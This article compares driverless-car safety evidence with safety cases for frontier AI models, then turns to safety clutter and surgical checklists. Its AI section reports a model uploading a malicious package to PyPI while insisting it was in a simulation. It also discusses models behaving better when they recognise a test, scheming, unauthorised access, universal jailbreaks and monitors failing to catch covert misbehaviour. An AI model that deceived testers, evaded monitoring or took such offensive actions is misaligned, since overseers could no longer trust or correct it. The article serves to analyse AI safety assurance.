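### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, these collisions were 96% rarer than for human drivers, and suspected serious injuries were 85% rarer. Waymo's record now covers 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers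 would have had over the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Operators of driverless cars had to report even a scratch, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To account for this difference, the researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

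That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

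The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the crash rate assumed for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes in police records, across the whole urban area.

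Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers with either benchmark. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, which is higher than the rate Teoh and colleagues calculated for it but still 55% below their overall rate of 1.49 for human drivers. This comparison is rough because the two sources cover different years and define injury crashes differently.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since nobody was inside the Waymo in nearly half of the 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does not by itself make the cars "safe". A British regulator applying the ALARP test would still ask what more Waymo could reasonably do.

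### How many miles a claim needs

None of these comparisons settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because fatal crashes are rare. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles. If a system has had no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from calculating how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record very unlikely. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

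If each mile counts as a trial, Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash give an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate anywhere from far below the human rate to almost three times as high. Average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving the same distance without a fatal crash.

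| Miles without a fatal crash | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 | About 2,700 times as high |
| 5 million | 60 | About 27 times as high |
| 50 million | 6 | About 2.7 times as high |
| 136 million | 2.2 | The same |

The rule applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and people have since died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. After one fatal crash the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3, whoever was at fault. A fleet with two fatal crashes would need to drive about 286 million miles to show that its fatal crash rate was below the human rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

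Smaller improvements take much longer to demonstrate. A fleet with a fatal crash rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive roughly 3 billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. If a new release has driven 5 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate, based on that evidence alone, is 27 times the human rate. Even at 5 million miles a week, the release would need about six months to reach 136 million miles, and Waymo might replace it before then.

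Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that researchers do the same for other safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far. But to apply the old miles to a new release, Waymo's safety case must also give reason to believe that the release is at least as safe as earlier ones, for instance by comparing how old and new releases perform in the same simulated situations.

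Less severe crashes can provide an early check. Average human drivers would have about seven injury crashes over 5 million miles, so a release with only one or two over that distance would already look better. But this check could miss a fault that rarely causes minor injuries but could still kill someone.

Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but it provides little information about mistakes that only software would make, because those did not occur in the original crashes.

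### Faults that crash rates miss

The comparisons with human drivers cover ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo expanded onto freeways in 2025, and on 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that restrictions and corrective measures followed. But on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic.

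The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

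Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore don't add to its crash rate, although a car that drives among road workers could easily kill one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Software recalls usually require an update rather than a garage visit. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other improves how cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer.

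An earlier recall may not have worked. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to stop them from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed because, according to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

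Human drivers pass stopped school buses illegally millions of times a year in the United States, so Waymo's violations do not show that its cars are worse than people. But the cars share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them at once, although an update can correct them all if it works.

The repeated failures are more worrying than a new fault would be, because any safety case for these cars depends on Waymo being able to tell whether a correction has worked. The cars entered construction zones again after corrective measures and apparently kept passing school buses after an update, so there is now evidence from two situations that Waymo could not tell. TÜV SÜD could have found every policy in order and still missed this problem, because it shows only in how the cars drive after an update.

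Waymo has a low crash rate but has also made corrections that failed. The crash data give good reason to think its cars injure fewer people on ordinary streets than average human drivers do, but don't justify sending them onto freeways. The DMV's order addresses this narrower problem by keeping the cars off freeways while the taxi service continues elsewhere.

### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

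On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

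Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV said they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had intended to play all of it, but that internet problems had probably kept regulators from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

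On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A California State Assembly document from 2026 lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

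Cruise's staff already had a recording of the dragging, so better logging would not have helped the DMV, which had to rely on the company to show it all the evidence. The DMV found out because a second agency knew more, which is a good reason to require operators to send the original recording of a serious crash to more than one regulator.

Public crash statistics also depend on operators' honesty. The companies write the crash descriptions that NHTSA publishes, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of them had something blacked out, and some had everything. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so a company with poor results could withhold it.

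Waymo's injury figures are more credible than any count of its cars' near misses, which only Waymo could supply. Injuries are much harder to hide because an injured person, another driver or a police officer can contradict the company. Waymo also uses police reports to classify the most serious injuries.

### What California now asks for

California replaced its rules for driverless cars in April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without withdrawing its permit.

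California is the only state that requires a specific number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Sidley contrasts the thresholds with research suggesting that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At the crash rate Teoh and colleagues found, an average human driver would have about a four in five chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-recorded crash. Completing a test of that length without a crash therefore can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The test can still reveal a very unsafe car, because one that crashed every 10,000 miles on average would have less than a 1% chance of finishing without a crash.

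The DMV therefore needs other evidence, and it asks for a "comprehensive description" of the company's safety case. This has to cover five subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a component fails
- the safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that is working as designed
- the safety of the AI
- cybersecurity
- day-to-day operations

The company must explain how its evidence supports the safety case, but it doesn't have to submit all the evidence. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also removed the word "completed" from the requirement because companies keep revising a safety case throughout a system's life. It doesn't require a single safety standard because several recognised approaches exist.

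The draft rules would have required a company to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that submitting every change with its supporting technical evidence could be burdensome. The DMV dropped the requirement. Companies now give the DMV a description when they apply for a permit or when the DMV asks for one.

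The DMV agreed to ease several other burdens. It no longer requires companies to explain the cause of every hard-braking event, list every route a truck might take or obtain a permit for each remote assistant. Companies must now report failures that matter for safety, rather than every time a system hands over control. For most of these changes, the department argued that it would still receive standard data and could ask about any particular incident.

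The California DMV kept the right to consult outside experts about a safety case. State law encourages it to seek expert advice, and the DMV argued that judging compliance takes the same expertise as writing the rules. In response to concerns about trade secrets, it pointed to exemptions in California's public records law and to the confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts. The industry's trade association welcomed the final rules as a "clear, workable path", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

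Asking for a description is a sensible way to start a review, but the DMV cannot tell from a description whether a company left out a bad test result. It should therefore also pick a few important claims, without warning, and ask for the original data behind them. These checks would work much like the repeat measurements at Gujarat's factories.

Dropping the duty to report changes is harder to defend, because a safety case can go out of date with the next software release. The DMV could have met the objection about "material" changes with a clearer trigger. For example, it could have required a report whenever events on the road contradict the safety case, such as a car entering a closed lane when the safety case says the cars stay out of closed lanes.

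The DMV could ask for evidence of this kind before lifting the freeway ban, which will remain until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. To be 95% confident that a car would enter fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes it met, the DMV would need to see about 3,000 such encounters without an entry, based on the 3/*n* rule. Most of those would have to take place in simulation, on a test track, or with a safety driver ready to brake, and the DMV would need a reason to believe that they resembled real roadworks.

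## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Waymo's safety case covers one task, and researchers can check it against crash counts. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, may be writing software for a bank, answering a student's chemistry questions and managing a hospital's appointments at the same time. There are no comparable counts for the harms that worry developers most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In 2024 two groups of researchers explored how developers could use safety cases to argue that such harms are unlikely.

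### The arguments proposed in 2024

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", a fixed period that they can extend only after a new assessment. The system includes the model, the monitoring software and the staff who review the software's warnings. The developer first names the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's files leaving the company's servers. It then argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause these outcomes, alone or together.

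The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the harm. Suppose the developer worries that a model could break into a hospital's network unaided. Experts playing the attacker list the ways it might try, then set test tasks that any model capable of the attack could do. They also train the model on examples of those tasks, so that it doesn't fail for lack of practice. If it still fails, it probably can't carry out the attack. But users may find better methods than the experts did, for instance by connecting the model to new software.

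For a more capable model, the developer may have to argue that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Testers then look for ways past the safeguards, assuming that some users, and perhaps the model itself, are trying as hard as they can to cause one. This standard is hard to meet. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The developer can also argue that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument, and it covers only the model's own conduct. A rare input might trigger behaviour that no test revealed, or a model might behave well in tests and misbehave later, when it has a better opportunity. In 2024 they thought that ruling out such problems would probably take fundamental advances. For still more powerful systems, they suggest relying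 on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. They expect developers to move through these arguments in order as models improve.

AI companies already had safety frameworks, which are policies containing promises such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer could keep every promise in a bad framework, so its safety case must also explain why keeping those promises makes the risk acceptable. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

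### Why models are harder to assure than pumps or aircraft

An insulin pump does one job, so its developers can list most of the ways it could hurt someone. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developers could never finish such a list. Clymer's and Buhl's groups deal with this by considering only catastrophes, which makes the work manageable but leaves out most of the harm a model could do.

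There is no agreed limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues, who define a catastrophe somewhat differently, give an example of 0.1% per deployment window, which is 10,000 times as high if the window lasts a year. A regulator would have to choose an actual number. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming the stricter limit directly would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, so a developer can only test individual steps of the safety case, such as whether the model can do a particular task.

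Because models change so quickly, Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and writing a new case once that allowance runs out. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders cannot confirm that the model they are using is the one the auditors tested. Published hashes of each component help solve this problem for operating systems.

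Unlike a pump, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. It can also mistake a real environment for a test. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic found clear evidence in the model's environment that it was on the real internet.

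Researchers have made some progress on the problem of models recognizing tests. One method is to replay an edited record, as investigators did after the July incident. When Anthropic edited the PyPI record to make it clearer what was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that another method, training, cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. But these rates also come from tests, so they are less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested.

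There has been less progress on acceptable risk. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps to fill.

### What companies published in 2026

Anthropic calls its documents "risk reports". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the company's earlier report on Claude Opus 4, explains that Anthropic chose a weaker term because AI safety had not reached the rigour that "safety case" implies. An internal team with access to the same information wrote a critique of the Opus 4 report, disagreeing with some of the framing but accepting the conclusion.

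Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about sabotage as numbered claims. The first relies on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards, and the second on tests of the model's behaviour. METR reviewed another part of the report and accepted its conclusion but not its evidence. Anthropic said in an April report on Claude Mythos Preview that it would ask everyone who reviewed the unredacted text whether the redactions were appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what a risk report contains and how outsiders review it.

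In September 2026 OpenAI went further in one respect, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

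### Whether the engineering methods carried over

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York criticised the work of Clymer's and Buhl's groups and the research that followed it. They think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method.

Their most serious complaint is that developers would justify a model after building it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests on the finished engine are only part of the evidence. The equivalent choices for a model include which texts about weapons to leave out of its training data. By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already made those choices and spent the money, so it is mostly choosing which guardrails to add. OpenAI's guidelines at least move the documentation earlier, into training.

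Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis weak. They ask whether, if only catastrophes count, a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. Engineers in other industries would record the fault earlier and track it. Tracking minor failures matters because they may be the only warning of a major one, as with gas leaks on oil platforms.

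Feakins and colleagues also object that some AI safety cases attach evidence to a claim without an argument linking the two. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. The objection is partly about notation, since every branch of a safety argument ends in evidence, including those in their own example. But no set of tests can show that a risk is zero, and writing out the reasoning would have made that problem clear.

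The broadest objection concerns borrowed authority. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the case for AI safety cases roughly as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries use safety cases.
2. Those industries have useful techniques that developers can apply to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that if no relevant techniques carry over, the second step gives the conclusion no support. That is correct, but Feakins and colleagues themselves find several that do. For example, AI researchers' "threat models" resemble engineers' hazardous events, and some researchers already draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that a developer can cite other industries' experience only as far as it follows their methods. Similarly, a hospital that copies pilots' checklists but fills them in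 after each operation can't cite aviation's safety record as evidence that its checklists work.

The first step is also weaker than it looks, because widespread use does not show that safety cases work. The conclusion could still be true for another reason, even if the nuclear industry's experience does not support it. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out an argument helps developers and reviewers find gaps in it.

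The York group's objection to risk cases is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues proposed that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing against each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases. But those were meant to replace safety cases and would have been written by the same people, not by independent experts challenging the safety case. The Nimrod's safety case had no such challenge.

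They also recommend the ALARP test for risks such as human extinction, where the possible harm seems infinite. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. Someone must still put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

### Greenblatt's objection

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases could make developers reason worse. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that it puts researchers in the position of defending a model, under pressure to make their employer look good. He also thinks a company would very likely carry on even if its researchers could not make a good case. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with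 staff. The report would not have to include an estimate of how high the risk is.

Greenblatt takes seriously the objection that this lets developers off too lightly. Evidence about new models is scarce, and companies can keep it scarce by not looking for it. The same lack of evidence sounds like a reason to pause when described as a failure to show that the model is safe, but like permission to continue when described as "no compelling evidence of danger". He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that criticising a bad one would be enough to make anyone act. As a compromise, he suggests that a developer could include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

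Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies only to a defence written at the end. Starting early makes it easier to act on bad findings, but it doesn't remove the pressure on researchers, because they still work for a company that wants to release its model. Greenblatt's remedy has the same weakness. A commenter on his essay doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its writers much more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

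The consequences of a failed safety argument probably matter more than the document's name. British oil companies found and fixed serious hazards while writing safety cases, and they knew that the regulator could keep a platform from operating. The British parliamentary committee lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in AI regulation. Greenblatt's objection is strong as long as companies can carry on even when the argument fails.

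### An assessor's questions for Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment (model behaviour that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable) is similar enough to a safety case that an engineering assessor could question it as one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through its claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

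Anthropic combines the three main arguments from 2024. It argues that its models probably lack the ability to misbehave covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably limit most of the damage.

An assessor would first look for missing hazards. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or undermining decisions in a major government. All eight involve intentional harm, so the analysis does not cover sloppy code or honest mistakes. Mowshowitz points to failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most of the harm there was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. He also objects that Anthropic prepared specifically for these eight dangers, so doing well on them is weak evidence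 of how it would handle an unexpected one.

The report's core threats do not include cyberattacks either. Yet Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if its models could misbehave covertly. For example, it argues that a model planning serious harm would have to think about it so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. Suppose a model needs 20 attempts and each has an independent 25% chance of detection. The chance that all 20 go undetected is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitor cannot recognise this kind of misbehaviour at all, the chance of missing every attempt rises to just over 10%, and more attempts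 would hardly reduce it.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it discovered three incidents of unauthorised access during its own tests only when it searched old transcripts. Anthropic may watch its everyday internal use more closely than its tests, but an assessor would want evidence of that.

Anthropic does better on openness. It discloses that it exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. This disclosure weakens Anthropic's own case, since much of the evidence that models can't hide misbehaviour comes from reading their reasoning. Anthropic also reports that some agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. ONR's inspectors look for this kind of candour, and the disclosures cover development as well as release, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. The report also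 includes a review by Claude, which raised one of the same doubts about the alignment tests as Mowshowitz. Including the review is a small step towards relying on AI advisers, though Claude was judging its own family of models.

An assessor also compares the documents with practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report said that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Any safety argument that assumed the classifiers covered all use would have been false for those eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself, which supports Greenblatt's view that a report should collect bad news as well as good.

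Finally, the assessor would ask what more Anthropic could reasonably do and who has the power to reject its answer. Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the risk they add in a world where other companies build similar ones. The second estimate may matter for policy, but it doesn't answer ONR's question, because the danger from competitors' models doesn't show that another safeguard would cost too much. The report didn't need a regulator's approval. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have asked for an outside review but had not, although METR later reviewed parts of the report.

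Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release its strongest internal model but was not slowing development broadly. A regulated operator that raised its estimate of a catastrophic risk would have to explain why it could safely continue. Anthropic could make its next rating more useful by saying in advance at which rating it would stop a training run or withdraw a model.

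## When safety work becomes overhead

Writing a risk report that cannot stop a training run still takes time that skilled people could have spent looking for faults. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", which is whether it prevents injuries. If the hospital's staff fill in a weekly form about the appointment agent, they are doing safety work, while the safety of work is whether patients get their scans.

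It is extremely difficult to demonstrate that injuries have been prevented, and Rae and Provan argue that organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. They still see a use for this work, because an organisation that did none could not convince regulators or customers that it was doing enough, and could not carry on its business. The weekly form may therefore be worth the hospital's effort even if it does nothing for patients.

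*Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post hostile to the paper, describes the paper's four kinds of safety work. Social work affirms that safety matters, demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds. They struggled to make physical changes within their organisations and often could not state an objective for their tasks.

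### How clutter builds up

Researchers use the term "safety clutter" for safety work that takes time and money without making anything safer. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of the construction industry by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, describes three ways it accumulates. The first is duplication, as when a clerk approves a deletion in the agent's prompt and then records the same approval in a spreadsheet. The second is generalisation, which applies a rule where the danger doesn't exist. After losing a scan booking, the hospital might require a doctor to approve every deletion, even of duplicate flu jab bookings. The third is over-specification, such as requiring a 40-field form to restore one booking.

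Safety clutter grows because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), companies often respond to a serious accident with a blanket rule that applies well beyond the work that caused it. Few events prompt managers to remove rules, and a manager who drops a check risks being blamed for the next accident, whether or not the check would have prevented it.

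Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced safety staff and visited 11 building sites. They distinguish pure clutter, which has little value however well people do it, from conditional clutter, which would be useful if people designed or used it differently. Pure clutter includes treating a company's overall injury rate as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injuries. A good risk assessment that workers can't find when they need it is conditional clutter, so the company should make it easier to find rather than scrap it.

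The researchers warn that removing too much safety work could weaken real protection, and they acknowledge that they need more evidence to show that clutter contributes to serious injuries. Their categories also depend heavily on the judgement of practitioners, who may dismiss a precaution against something that has never happened on site. In a trial, an Australian water utility at least judged its routines one by one. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that the trial recommended abandoning "Stop Think Act Review" cards but keeping permits to work, with caution.

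### The same checklist, with different results

Surgical checklists show how hard it can be to tell a useful safeguard from overhead. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, which surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, seemed to save lives when it was introduced at eight hospitals around the world. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients from before its introduction with 3,955 from afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

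Better-timed antibiotics may explain some of the improvement. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals changed where staff gave them. At one hospital that share rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at another hospital, 94% of patients were already receiving all six safety measures that the researchers tracked. Complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though that figure did not change. Better teamwork might explain this drop, as might staff taking more care because they knew researchers were studying them.

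The Canadian province of Ontario then made its hospitals publicly report how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

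One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. From July 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian clinicians, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said staff marked checklists as complete when they were not. An Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Hospitals had also provided little training.

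Safety records can differ widely from practice. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched recordings of 45 operations in one Danish operating room. The medical records listed 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the researchers saw staff complete only 47%. The true gap may be a little smaller, because the researchers counted only items that someone said aloud and would have missed silent checks.

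Another explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and each hospital had a local leader and management support. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent, because about 61% of its operations were day cases and many were eye operations. That can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients did not fall significantly either. But the contrast is smaller for the 2009 study's four hospitals in rich countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

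The Ontario result also doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit from the surgical checklist. It is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which excludes the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009 but not a smaller improvement. If the checklist caused the small fall in deaths, it prevented about 64 in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

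Later studies suggest that checklists work when teams actually use them. In a Norwegian trial, groups of surgical staff at two hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Haugen (2020) reports that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% where staff followed it most fully. That comparison could overstate the checklist's effect, since teams may find it easier to complete for straightforward patients. Across all operations after its introduction, complications still fell to 12.4%, according to Haugen's *Safe Surgery Program Meeting* (2018), and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the change in deaths was not statistically significant.

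In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme in which they adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale and coached their teams. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* reports that their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in three years, while the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.71%. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be better run in other ways, so the checklist probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

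The Norwegian trial is the strongest evidence that the checklist itself helps. Ontario's result was disappointing probably in part because teams used the checklist poorly, though nobody measured how they used it. A hospital that buys an AI agent could make the same mistake if it requires staff to tick "output reviewed" and only counts the ticks.

### A report California stopped asking for

Regulators sometimes remove a requirement. Companies testing driverless cars in California had to report every disengagement, meaning each time a person or the car itself switched off self-driving mode. The California DMV dropped these reports in 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

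A high disengagement count can result from bad software or from careful drivers. Suppose two companies each test for 10,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 50 times, twice because the software has failed. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 10 times, eight of them because of software failures. The first company looks five times worse in the disengagement reports, although its software failed a quarter as often. Publishing these counts could also discourage drivers from taking over when they should.

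Companies now report only the times a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this change, which would save it work, but the argument for it is sound. The new reports give companies more discretion, because they have to decide whether the software failed or the driver was just being careful. The DMV could check those decisions by requesting recordings of a few randomly chosen takeovers.

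### What AI safeguards cost

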